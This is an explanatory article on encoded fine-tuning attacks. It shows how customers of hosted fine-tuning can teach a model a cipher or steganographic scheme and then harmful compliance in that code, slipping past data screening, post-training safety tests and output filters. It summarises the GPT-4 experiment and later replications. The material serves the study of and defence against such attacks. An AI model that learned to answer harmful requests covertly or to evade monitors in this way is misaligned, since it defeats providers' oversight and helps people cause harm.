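# Encoded fine-tuning attacks and the limits of content screening

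## What does a provider of hosted fine-tuning check, and when?

The developer of a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, first trains it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then to follow instructions and decline certain requests. Fine-tuning adds a much smaller round of training on examples chosen for a particular job. Most customers who pay for it have ordinary purposes, such as a furniture shop that wants answers in its own tone of voice or an insurer that wants claims sorted into its own categories.

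Several companies sell fine-tuning as a service. Customers can use it to teach a model harmful behaviour, so these companies screen the data customers upload and the tuned model's outputs. An encoded fine-tuning attack gets around this screening by teaching the model a code and then training it on harmful examples written in that code, so that neither the data nor the outputs look harmful. To judge such an attack, we need to know which checks a provider runs, when it runs them, and how well they work against attacks that don't disguise harmful content.

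### The service, step by step

In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples, and the provider trains and serves the adapted model without releasing its weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the process as of 4 June 2026. The customer builds a file of prompts, each paired with the response the model should give. For the furniture shop, one pair might be "Does the oak table come in white?" and a two-sentence reply in the shop's style. The customer uploads the file, picks a base model and starts a job. Training adjusts the weights to make responses like those in the file more probable. The customer then gets an identifier for the new model and sends prompts to it as to any other OpenAI model. OpenAI accepts files with as few as ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100.

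*Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the encoded attack, assumes that the attacker can upload any dataset, send the tuned model any prompt and read its outputs. It also assumes that the provider can inspect or alter the dataset before training, and can read and block the traffic afterwards.

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses all of those opportunities. Anyone can download the weights and train them on any data, on a private machine, so the developer has no file to inspect and no traffic to filter. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, likewise separates attackers who can read and edit the weights from attackers who can only upload data to a hosted service and observe the outputs.

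On paper, a hosted customer has much less control over a model than someone who has its weights. But a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, argued that selling fine-tuning access brings the risk of a closed model closer to that of an open one. This is because of how models learn to refuse.

### Refusal training, and how it comes undone

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, using example refusals and human ratings of its answers. Fine-tuning can change the weights that refusal training adjusted, because nothing locks them in place. If a customer trains the model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers, the model again becomes more likely to comply than to refuse, even with requests that were not in the training file.

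According to the Stanford HAI brief, researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM needed only ten training examples and less than $0.20 to break the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The tuned model then complied with a wide range of harmful requests, including requests for malware and hate speech. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model and the price dates from that time, but ten examples is also the smallest file OpenAI accepts, so a provider could not stop this attack by rejecting small jobs.

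Customers can do the same damage by accident. Li and colleagues found in experiments that fine-tuning on purely benign samples can weaken the safety behaviour of models already trained to follow instructions. They call the wider effect safety alignment drift, which covers refusing too much as well as too little. A provider therefore can't conclude that a customer is malicious because their tuned model refuses less than it used to, or that a model is safe because its training file is harmless.

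### The yardsticks

Two sorts of measurement run through this subject, one for models and one for monitors.

The usual measure for models is the harmful output rate, the share of a fixed list of harmful requests with which the model complies. Halawi and colleagues use AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GPT-4 judged each response as refusal, compliance or neither, and only compliance counted. Before any tuning, GPT-4 scored 0.6%, or about three requests in 520. For comparison, Halawi and colleagues quote 80.8% for an earlier attack by Pelrine and colleagues, which fine-tuned GPT-4 without disguising anything. The rate measures only willingness, and a willing model can still give poor answers, so Halawi and colleagues test ability separately.

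A monitor is a classifier or model that reads training data, prompts or outputs and flags what breaks the rules. Its true positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Halawi and colleagues ask for high recall and high precision, where precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Precision depends heavily on how rare harmful cases are. Suppose ten of 10,000 uploaded files are malicious. A monitor with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% catches nine of the ten but also blocks about 100 files from honest customers, so only about one blocked file in twelve is malicious.

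### Four points at which a provider can act

Before training, the provider runs a classifier on the uploaded examples and rejects the file if it finds harmful content. Halawi and colleagues reported in 2024 that OpenAI ran a moderation model on every row and rejected the dataset if even one was flagged. When they submitted their harmful data in plain English, without encoding, the model flagged 99% of it and OpenAI rejected the job.

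This baseline is strong, and the one-row rule makes it stronger. If a classifier catches each harmful row with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of *n* harmful rows is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Even a weak classifier that catches one harmful row in ten would stop a file with 50 such rows 99.5% of the time. To get through, an attacker has to reduce the detection rate per row to almost zero.

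The same arithmetic also affects honest customers. With a false positive rate of one row in a thousand, a harmless file of 1,000 rows has a 63% chance of rejection if errors are independent, which is only a rough assumption because rows in one file tend to resemble each other. Customers do complain about rejections. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Ayala (2025) described a job that failed because the check had counted 70 violations for violence. The company needed those examples to build a classifier. Microsoft had already approved it to change the content filters on deployed models, but that approval did not cover the training check. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum from about October 2025, a customer insisted that a rejected file was clean and complained that OpenAI had never explained what triggers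 the "unsafe training file" error. Both accounts are one-sided and unverified, and neither gives an error rate.

The provider can add its own examples of proper refusals to the customer's data, or use other forms of regularisation, which constrain training so that the model keeps its safe behaviour. This is the natural remedy when fine-tuning weakens that behaviour by accident. It doesn't involve judging the customer, so it produces no false accusations. Neither OpenAI's guide nor Microsoft's description of its safety evaluation mentions such a step.

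**Testing the tuned model.** After training, the provider sends harmful requests to the new model and withholds it if it complies too often. This test can catch safety drift caused by benign data, which no dataset screen would find, but the results are noisy. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested 150 checkpoints tuned from two base models on two datasets, and found that safety scores varied with changes that ought not to matter, such as a different random seed. A model near the pass mark may therefore pass or fail partly by luck.

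**Filtering prompts and outputs.** Once the model is in use, a classifier can read prompts and outputs, block individual messages, and shut off a model whose messages it flags too often. This is the only one of the four checks that covers the customer's actual requests, which testers have to guess at before release.

*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) groups dataset filtering, tests of the tuned model and moderation during use under the name pointwise detection, which means judging each training example or conversation on its own. These checks all examine the text itself, so they are also forms of content-based screening. Halawi and colleagues think a combination of the four measures works well against attacks that predate their own, and call it "fairly straightforward" to get both high precision and high recall. The dispute over content-based screening is therefore about data that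 is not openly harmful.

### What providers state, and who can still tune

These services are changing quickly, and the statements below hold for their dates.

OpenAI's June 2026 guide describes the test of the tuned model in most detail. OpenAI scores the model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm instructions and advice on illicit acts. Each category has a pass threshold, and if too many examples fail, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. The guide does not describe screening the uploaded file. The evidence for that screening comes from the 2024 experiment and later customer complaints.

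Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models through Azure, is more explicit about the data. *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, in a copy from November 2025, covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and describes two checks. Before training, Microsoft evaluates the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and fails the job if anything exceeds a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the model and scores the replies in the same four categories. Instructions for fraud or for writing malware do not obviously fit any of the four, though OpenAI's "illicit" category would cover them. Microsoft stores no training data for these evaluations and keeps only the verdict, deployable or not. In a transparency note, as it stood on 22 April 2026, Microsoft repeated that it evaluates both the training data and the outputs of tuned models, at thresholds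 that customers cannot change.

Google's clearest statements concern the model in use. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, as of 25 July 2026, describes filters that block harmful responses from its Gemini models but "don't directly influence the model's behavior". Customers can adjust the thresholds of some filters, and Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)*, from April 2026, adds that others are not configurable. It is unclear whether Google also screens the examples that customers upload for tuning, and what checks Amazon makes at any stage. This gap in the evidence does not suggest that the checks are missing.

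The number of people who can tune the leading closed models is shrinking. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, as of 3 August 2026, lists the stages in which the company is closing its fine-tuning service. Organisations that had never tuned a model could no longer start tuning jobs from 7 May 2026, nor could those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days from 2 July. On 6 January 2027, new jobs end for everybody. The table combines these dates with the models in OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide of 25 August 2026 and the retirement schedule Microsoft showed on 9 June 2026.

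| Model | New tuning jobs at OpenAI | New tuning jobs at Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 | Until 14 October 2026; existing customers at least until 14 April 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Base model shuts down on 23 October 2026 | Same as GPT-4.1 |
| GPT-4o | With image inputs; active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 | Until 1 October 2026; existing customers at least until 1 April 2027 |
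| GPT-4o mini | Not on the August list | Same as GPT-4o |
| o4-mini | Base model shuts down on 23 October 2026 | Until 16 October 2026; existing customers at least until 16 April 2027 |

Some newer models can still be fine-tuned. In May 2026, Microsoft announced that reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 was generally available to approved customers. In this method, a grader scores the model's answers and training favours those with high scores. Microsoft also offers hosted tuning of open models, and added new ones at its Ignite conference in late 2025, including Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Screening protects much less with open models, because a customer Microsoft turns away can download the same weights and train them elsewhere.

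OpenAI gives no safety reason for closing its fine-tuning service, but the effect resembles a compromise that Halawi and colleagues proposed in 2024. They suggested limiting tuning of the most capable models to trusted partners and monitoring how those partners use it. OpenAI already restricted GPT-4 tuning in this way when they published their paper. The version of GPT-4 that Halawi and colleagues attacked is due to shut down on 23 October 2026.

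## How can training data teach harmful behaviour without looking harmful?

Content screening works when the text that would teach a harmful behaviour is readable. An encoded fine-tuning attack puts that text in a code that the customer and the tuned model can decode but the provider's monitor can't.

### Two stages of training

Halawi and colleagues split the training into two stages. In the first, the examples teach the model to read and write a code that is new to it, and every message is harmless once decoded. In the second, the examples pair harmful requests with helpful answers, all written in the code. The customer can then send the tuned model an encoded request and decode its encoded answer on a private computer.

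As a harmless example, suppose a provider banned gardening advice, trained its model to decline gardening questions and ran a monitor that flagged any text on the subject. The monitor would flag a training file that paired "How do I keep my ferns alive?" with "Water the plants". So the customer teaches the model a code using examples about capital cities and cake recipes, then adds gardening questions and answers in that code. If the training works, the model will answer an encoded question about pruning roses, although no example mentioned roses. It will still decline the same question in plain English, just as the GPT-4 model that Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned still refused harmful requests in plain text. A provider that tests the model only in plain English will therefore find nothing wrong.

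Pointwise detection has little to detect here, because the first-stage rows are harmless and the second-stage rows are harmful but unreadable. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which rebuilt the attack to test a way of auditing tuned models, says for this reason that the attack "might be undetectable from the training data alone". In their survey, Li and colleagues call the method "encoding-obfuscated malicious fine-tuning" and treat it separately from attacks in which every sample is harmless even to someone who can read it.

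Encoding also brings the detection rate per row close to zero, which an attacker needs to get past OpenAI's one-row rule. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) ran OpenAI's moderation classifier on harmful prompts in seven codes. The classifier flagged none of the prompts in six codes and 0.2% in the seventh. Even at 0.2% per row, a file with 50 harmful rows would pass about nine times in ten, if the classifier's errors are independent.

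### What has to be true for it to work

The model must be able to learn the code. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* originally included two stronger ciphers: a simple version of RSA, the kind of encryption that protects much internet traffic, and an autokey cipher, which uses the message itself as part of its key. It dropped both because the tuned model, Llama 3.1 70B, could not produce harmful answers in either. Halawi and colleagues similarly found that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not effectively learn a letter code that GPT-4 could. This requirement therefore gets easier to meet as models improve, and both teams expect later models to learn harder codes.

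The model also has to apply what it learns from the encoded examples to new encoded requests, since the attacker already has the answers in the training file. The first stage makes this possible by teaching the model to use the code as another way of writing English. An encoded example of compliance can then teach it to comply in general, much as a plaintext example would. Without that stage, the encoded rows would be strings of symbols with no connection to any request. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) therefore uses a model that never learned the cipher as the control in its own copy of the attack, because training such a model on the encoded data should have no effect.

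After the first stage alone, which used no harmful training data, GPT-4 complied with about a quarter of the encoded harmful requests that Halawi and colleagues sent it. The second stage raised that to nearly all. The first stage probably works on its own because refusal training is mostly in ordinary language. In 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt named this kind of failure mismatched generalisation, in which a model has an ability in some domain, such as reading a code, that its safety training does not cover.

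Finally, the monitor must be unable to read the code. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, the attack can evade a provider's defences as long as the defender doesn't know the cipher. But evasion depends at least as much on the monitor's abilities as on the cipher's secrecy.

### Codes the model already knows

Large language models learn many codes during their original training because those codes are common online. Base64 writes any data using 64 common characters, and email programs use it for attachments. The Caesar cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. An attacker who used one of these could skip the first stage.

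Halawi and colleagues tested whether codes that a model already understands would hide harmful content. They decoded the harmful answers their fine-tuned model had produced, re-encoded them in Base64 and in a Caesar cipher with a shift of three, and asked ordinary GPT-4 to judge them. It labelled 99.2% of the Base64 answers and 99.4% of the Caesar cipher answers as harmful, compared with 99.4% of the same answers in plain English. If a model can understand a code without extra training, another copy of the model can monitor text written in that code.

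This holds only when the monitor is about as capable as the model it watches. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged nothing in six of the codes, including ASCII, which replaces each character with its standard computer number. ASCII is a public code that GPT-4 reads easily, but it was enough to defeat the classifier, a much smaller model trained to score text in a set of harm categories.

Providers could replace a weak monitor with a stronger one, but fine-tuning on a new code creates a harder problem because it gives the tuned model an ability that the original lacks. Even if the provider uses its best model as the monitor, that model has not been fine-tuned on the customer's data. Halawi and colleagues attribute the difficulty of detection to this gap, and they chose a letter code at random so that GPT-4 would almost certainly never have seen it.

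### Gibberish and ordinary prose

The codes in these experiments fall into two kinds, which look very different on the page. A substitution cipher replaces each letter with another according to a fixed table. With one arbitrary table, "water the plants" becomes:

> kqmvd mzv jcqxmb

Every *t* has become an *m* and every *a* a *q*, and anyone with the table can reverse the process.

Steganography hides a message inside text that reads as ordinary and innocent. The familiar case is the acrostic, a poem whose first letters spell a name when read down the page. The same trick works with whole words. Here the message is the first word of each sentence:

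> Water ran down the gutters all night. The neighbours slept through it. Plants lay flattened on the balcony by morning.

Encoding makes the message longer, turning three words into twenty. Suppose the imaginary provider with the gardening ban ran three checks on each version.

| Check | Letter table | Hidden in prose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content classifier | Low score for gardening and everything else | Low score, though the word "plants" may raise it a little |
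| Language detector | Not English, perhaps no known language | English |
| Human reader | Plainly a code, subject unknown | A short note about a storm |

The letter table gets past the content classifier but looks unusual to the other two. A provider could reject any file that isn't in a recognisable language, and Halawi and colleagues acknowledge that this might stop their letter code. It would also block some honest customers. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* lists protein data among the legitimate uses of fine-tuning, and a protein sequence is a long string of letters that a language detector would not classify as English. Source code and languages with few speakers could be wrongly rejected too.

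The prose version passes a language check because it is English, but the words of the hidden message are still visible in the text. Halawi and colleagues used a scheme of this kind, and GPT-4 judged the undecoded answers harmful somewhat more often than answers in the letter code. They suspect that GPT-4 recognised some of these answers as harmful from individual words, such as the name of a drug.

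A human reader who went through the whole file, instead of one row, would do better than the table suggests, since hundreds of disjointed little stories would look odd. In the original experiment, even an unsuspicious reader would have noticed the code, because the first-stage examples named it and described it in plain English. OpenAI's screening checked for harmful content, which examples that teach a code don't contain, so it let the files through. A provider could refuse any file that contains an unexplained code, but that would mean judging what the customer might intend, which is a different check from the ones OpenAI ran.

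### Why a weak cipher is enough

A letter table is a very weak cipher by cryptographic standards because it preserves patterns of English such as how often each letter appears. The most common letters in English are *e*, *t*, *a* and *o*, so the most common symbols in a long encoded text probably stand for them. Al-Kindi, a scholar in Baghdad, described this method around the year 850. It makes trying every possible table unnecessary. The first letter can become any of 26, the next any of the remaining 25, and so on, which gives 26! or about 4 × 10²⁶ tables. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 13 billion years.

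Information theory gives an estimate of how much text the codebreaker needs. Choosing one table out of 26! takes log₂(26!), or about 88 bits of information. A letter picked at random from the alphabet would carry 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that each letter really carries only about 1.5. The difference, 3.2 bits, is what each encoded letter reveals about the table, so

88.4 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 28 letters

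are enough in principle to leave a single sensible reading. "Water the plants" has 14 letters and falls short, so the encoded line above is ambiguous by itself. In practice a codebreaker wants more than the minimum, and Halawi and colleagues put the figure at around 100 characters. A single encoded paragraph contains several times that, and a training file contains many paragraphs.

The attack still works because a content classifier does not decode text. It scores text for harm using patterns learned from readable text, and the encoded rows contain none of those patterns. A provider could run a codebreaking program on every row before classifying it, and for simple letter tables this would take little compute. But the program would not decode the storm note, which needs a different method, and the provider would have to guess in advance which kinds of code to look for.

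Language models can do some of this decoding, though the evidence is mixed. *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025) trained a model of the same general design as GPT-4 to undo letter tables. Given examples that matched encoded letters with plain ones, the model did slightly better than letter counting on tables it had never seen. General-purpose models are less reliable. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that some partly understood an encoded text but could not decrypt it accurately. Partial understanding may be enough for a monitor, which needs to know what a text is about, not its exact wording. *Rashid* (2026) reports that language models are "far from capable" of undoing an unknown letter table when they don't know the underlying language either. A provider whose customer works in English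 would face an easier task.

A stronger cipher would not help the attacker much, because the model has to read and write the code fluently without a separate decoding program, and RSA has already proved too hard for that. Useful codes are simple enough for a model to learn but unfamiliar enough that the monitor can't read them. In 2024 and 2025, attackers had many such codes to choose from because monitors did no decoding at all.

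### Where the idea came from

This attack combines older techniques. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In *Poison Attacks against Text Datasets with Conditional Adversarially Regularized Autoencoder* (2020), Chan, Tay and colleagues planted a backdoor in a text classifier by corrupting 1% of its training data. When they added the trigger to an input, the classifier gave the answer they wanted more than 80% of the time. Halawi and colleagues compare their tuned model to a backdoored one because it behaves well in plaintext and badly in encoded text.

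Encoded fine-tuning attacks only partly resemble backdoor attacks. A typical backdoor attacker slips bad examples into someone else's training data and hopes to fool whoever uses the model later. With hosted fine-tuning, the attacker controls the whole training file, uses the resulting model, and tries to fool the provider. A backdoor trigger only switches a behaviour on, whereas the code carries both the request and the answer, so it has to hide the conversation as well as the training data.

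*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to disguise the training examples themselves. The researchers wanted a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative to label any sentence mentioning a certain James Bond film as positive. They could have added negative sentences about the film labelled "positive", but anyone who noticed the fault could have searched the data for the title and deleted them. Instead, they used an automatic search to replace words until the examples shared none with the title. One example became "J flows brilliant is great".

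Fifty such examples, in a training set of about 67,000, made the program misjudge 49% of the negative sentences that named the film. Fifty examples that openly used the title raised this to 100%, so concealment roughly halved the effect. Accuracy on other reviews fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points, so a routine test would show little sign of the attack. Halawi and colleagues describe their own attack as related to this work. Wallace and colleagues only had to keep one phrase out of the data, while an encoded attack has to hide an entire subject from several checks.

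The use of codes came from attacks that involve no training. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, prompted GPT-4 in codes it had already learned, including Morse and a Caesar cipher, and included a few encoded examples of unsafe answers. On questions about crime, 73.4% of its replies in the Caesar cipher were unsafe, against 1.0% when the examples and questions were in plain English. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, was safer only because it could hardly write a sensible reply in the cipher. Halawi and colleagues tried the same approach with the same letter shift on their own list of requests, and GPT-4 complied with 34.0% of them. When they used Base64, following an earlier method, it complied with only 1.5%. Safety training therefore carries over to familiar codes to some extent, but how far seems to depend on the code and the request.

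Yuan and colleagues also tried a code they made up using a random letter table, but it failed even when they gave GPT-4 more than ten examples. They concluded that the model could use only letter codes it had seen in its original training. Attackers who relied on prompting were therefore limited to codes GPT-4 knew, which a GPT-4 monitor could also read. Fine-tuning removed this limit by teaching the model a new code first.

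*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) claims in its title that attackers no longer need to fine-tune a model. If newer models can learn an invented code from a prompt, a monitor built on one of them might learn it from the customer's own training file. When Halawi and colleagues gave 25 encoded samples to GPT-4 in 2024, it could not work out the code.

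## What did the experiment on GPT-4 find, and has it been repeated?

Halawi and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, presented their attack at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. They attacked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when they ran the experiment, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI had given them early access as part of its red-teaming programme, in which outsiders attack a product and report the weaknesses they find.

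The experiment tested two versions of the attack, one using a letter table and one using steganography, on the 520 AdvBench requests, with untuned GPT-4 as the judge. The results table covers the letter-table version. The "code only" model went through only the first of the two training stages, which used harmless text.

| Model and request | Complied | Refused | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
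| Untuned GPT-4, plaintext request | 0.6% | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Untuned GPT-4, encoded request | 3.8% | 1.2% | 95.0% |
| Tuned model, plaintext request | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Tuned model, encoded request, answer left in code | 4.2% | 4.6% | 91.1% |
| Tuned model, encoded request, answer decoded | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Code only, plaintext request | 1.7% | 98.3% | 0.0% |
| Code only, encoded request | 25.8% | 73.9% | 0.4% |

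The fine-tuned model refused only three of the 520 encoded requests. The steganographic version was almost as effective. GPT-4 judged 95.1% of its answers harmful after decoding, compared with 9% before.

For comparison, Halawi and colleagues quote 53.8% for an attack by Zou and colleagues that used only prompts. That attack works in plain English, so a provider that reads its customers' messages has a fair chance of noticing it.

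### The four checkpoints

Only the first checkpoint, the screening of the uploaded file, was OpenAI's own, and both encoded files passed it.

The "code only" model shows that a better classifier would not have solved the whole problem. Even if a provider had deleted every harmful row, training on the harmless rows that taught the code would still have produced a model that complied with about a quarter of encoded requests. To prevent that, the provider would have had to stop customers from teaching the model a code at all.

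No figure shows how well the second checkpoint works, in which the provider mixes its own examples of refusals into the training data. Halawi and colleagues argue that it would not help, because a model can learn to behave differently in different contexts. Their results are consistent with this. The tuned model already refused every harmful request in plain English but almost none that were encoded, so more training on plain-English refusals would have reinforced what it already did.

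The third checkpoint is the safety test after tuning. The tuned model refused all 520 plaintext requests, three more than GPT-4 had refused before tuning. A provider that compared the two scores would have wrongly concluded that the customer had made the model slightly safer.

That score was accurate for plain English requests, which the model did refuse. Testing 5,000 plaintext requests would have given the provider a more precise measurement of the same thing. A safety test measures how often a model complies with requests like those in the test, so it is informative about other requests only if the model treats them in much the same way. That is a reasonable assumption for an ordinary model, which usually declines a reworded version of a question it has declined. Encoded fine-tuning makes the assumption unjustified by changing how the model responds to one form of writing while leaving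 its responses to all other forms unchanged.

In the earlier example, the provider that banned gardening advice would have to ask about roses in the customer's code to catch the customer's model. But it wrote its test before the customer chose a code, and it gives every model the same test. A tester could try to work out the code from the training file, which the provider holds. The test would then no longer be fixed, because the tester would have to write new questions for each customer.

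The "code only" model is further evidence that the plaintext score is a poor guide to safety. It complied with nine plaintext requests, probably because even harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. The plaintext test therefore ranks the model trained to be harmful as safest, untuned GPT-4 second and the model trained on harmless text last. The counts are small and the order may partly be luck, but a provider that rejected the worst scorer would have rejected the customer who trained on harmless text.

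At the fourth checkpoint, a filter reads prompts and answers while the model is in use. Halawi and colleagues acted as the provider, with GPT-4 as the filter, and it labelled 22 of the 520 encoded answers harmful. This is hardly a signal, because the filter also labelled 20 of untuned GPT-4's replies to the same encoded requests harmful, and untuned GPT-4 could not read the code. The filter seems to produce a few false alarms when it is given text it doesn't understand. Its instructions also stated that the request was harmful, a hint that a filter in real use would not have.

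The large "unclear" share is more useful to a defender, because a provider could block any answer its filter can't read. This would have stopped nine in ten of the encoded answers, but like a language check on the training file, it would also block some honest customers and do little against steganography.

The steganographic answers set off the filter about twice as often, at 9%. A filter that judges each message alone lets the other 91% through, but the provider can count alarms per customer. If each answer independently has a 9% chance of raising an alarm, a customer who receives 25 harmful answers has about a 90% chance of raising at least one. Whether counting helps depends on how often honest customers raise alarms, which the experiment did not measure.

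### What "complied" means

The gap between 0.6% and 99.4% is too wide to be explained by errors in judging. The smaller figures are less certain, because a model that complied with one plaintext request in 200 would still score zero on a list of 520 about 7% of the time, and tuning the model again could alone shift the score.

It is harder to say what an attacker would gain from a model that complies. The AdvBench requests that Halawi and colleagues print alongside their results are mostly blunt one-line orders to write, build or explain something criminal. They are good for testing refusal because GPT-4 recognised nearly all of them as harmful before tuning. But someone planning a real crime would more likely ask a series of specific questions and follow up on the answers, which these requests don't test.

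The judge, GPT-4, checked whether each answer refused the request and, if not, whether it was harmful and on topic. It was not asked to check whether the answer was correct, detailed or hard to find elsewhere. Some of the answers that Halawi and colleagues chose at random to publish show why this matters. When asked for a hateful website, the model claimed to have created one with articles, videos and a forum, but it had produced only a paragraph of text. When asked for a program to get at confidential data, it advised a strong understanding of computer networks and warned that the project might be illegal. GPT-4 marked both answers as compliance.

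A model can answer a harmful request without refusing, yet too vaguely to help, so the 99.4% is best read as the rate at which the model no longer refused. The share of answers that would give a criminal real help must be lower, but nobody measured by how much. The separate test of ability used school-level science questions, so it doesn't fill this gap.

Another concern is whether a language model can be trusted as a judge, particularly when GPT-4 is grading a tuned copy of itself. Later work gives some reassurance about the general method. Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *No, of course I can!*, used the newer GPT-4o as judge and checked several hundred of its verdicts by hand, to make sure that human and model grading gave similar shares of harmful answers. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* used StrongREJECT, which rates how useful an answer would be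 to the person asking. This is closer to what matters, but a grader's rating of usefulness is not evidence that anyone could act on the advice.

### Later attempts

The closest repeat is by Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. They needed working attacks to test a detection method, so they trained GPT-4.1 on both of the original codes through OpenAI's service. They measured compliance on a different list, HEx-PHI, which has 330 harmful requests, and used GPT-4o as the judge. They kept only attacks that they had confirmed worked, and the attacks with each code met that test. As in the 2024 experiment, the attacked models looked fairly safe on ordinary plaintext requests, and the harm appeared only when the researchers wrote the requests in the way the training data called for.

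The attack also works on an open model. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* reports seven successful versions on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, each with a different code. Three of the seven used letter tables of the 2024 kind and one used the original steganographic scheme. The other three were new to this attack, so its success does not depend on a peculiarity of the codes that Halawi and colleagues happened to choose. (The paper credits the steganographic version of the 2024 attack with a 99.4% success rate. That figure belongs to the letter table.)

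*Invisible Safety Threat*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, reported that an attack based on steganography worked on GPT-4.1 and three open models, and that a safety classifier rated all the harmful outputs as safe.

Kazdan and colleagues had much less success. They tried a letter code on three small open models, with seven to nine billion weights, to compare with their own attack. After this tuning, Llama 3 8B complied with 8% of the harmful requests, Mistral 7B with 10% and Gemma 2 9B with 15%. Llama 3 8B had complied with 8.7% before any tuning, so the attack did not make it more compliant. Training the same model on openly harmful data raised its rate to 96%, and even ordinary harmless fine-tuning raised it to 47%. However, OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged none of the encoded data.

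Kazdan and colleagues attributed the failure to the size of the models and the limited training data they allowed themselves. This fits Halawi and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not learn the letter code either. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* likewise found that larger models lose less of their ability when they work with encoded text.

A second possible explanation is that the successful repeats were not fully independent of the original. Three of the 2024 researchers gave the Llama 3.1 70B team guidance and parts of their code, and Egler and colleagues generated their training data with the Llama team's tools. Kazdan and colleagues worked from the published description. Some detail in the shared code may matter more than the written account suggests, but model size seems the more likely cause, given how badly GPT-3.5 Turbo did when the original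 team tested it. Building the attack from the description alone and trying it on a large model would settle the question.

### Disclosure, access and use

Halawi and colleagues worked with OpenAI throughout and gave it more than 90 days' notice before publishing. They said outsiders could not launch the attack at that time because OpenAI still restricted GPT-4 fine-tuning to trusted partners. The models that the public could fine-tune were too weak for the attack.

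This did not last, and by January 2025 Kazdan and colleagues were tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's service for an unrelated attack. Later that year, Egler and colleagues used the same service to tune GPT-4.1 with the two original codes, which the 2024 paper had described in full. OpenAI's checks did not stop either job, although the company had received notice of the codes at least a year earlier. The team's tuning jobs cost $120 on average. OpenAI may have had other defences, such as reviews of suspicious accounts, that a research project would not necessarily set off.

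All of these groups ran the attack to study it, as did *Introspection Adapters* and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. It is unclear whether anyone has used it outside research. Public reports would be a poor guide, because a customer who succeeds triggers none of the alerts that would lead to a report.

Someone who wants a model without refusals can also fine-tune an open one, so attacking a closed model is worth the trouble only if it still outperforms open models when working in encoded text.

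## How much ability does a model lose when it works in code?

Models usually perform worse when they work in code. The more ability a model loses, the smaller the threat, because a model that answers every request but gets most of the answers wrong is of little use to a criminal.

Capability cost is the ability a model loses when it works in a code instead of plaintext. Researchers usually express it as a share of the plaintext score:

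capability cost = (plaintext score − encoded score) ÷ plaintext score

If the furniture shop's model answers 80 of 100 questions about wood correctly in English but only 60 in code, the loss is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%.

### Measuring ability without harmful questions

This loss is hard to measure on harmful requests. The grader has to know, for example, whether a weapon design would work, and needs a model that never refuses for comparison. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by getting models to refuse harmless questions about mathematics and biology. They then attacked the models with eight known methods and counted the correct answers among the replies that were not refusals. The "tax" in their title is the loss given by the formula above.

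The loss of ability ranged from almost nothing to 92%, even between methods that stopped refusals about equally well, so counting refusals is a poor way to measure how useful the answers are. Ordinary fine-tuning in plain English was among the methods that reduced ability least. If an encoded fine-tuning attack makes a model much less able, the likely cause is therefore the code.

Halawi and colleagues measured ability more simply. They used the 1,172 school-level, multiple-choice science questions in ARC-Challenge, which no model refuses. They encoded the questions and answer choices, and the tuned model had to reply in code.

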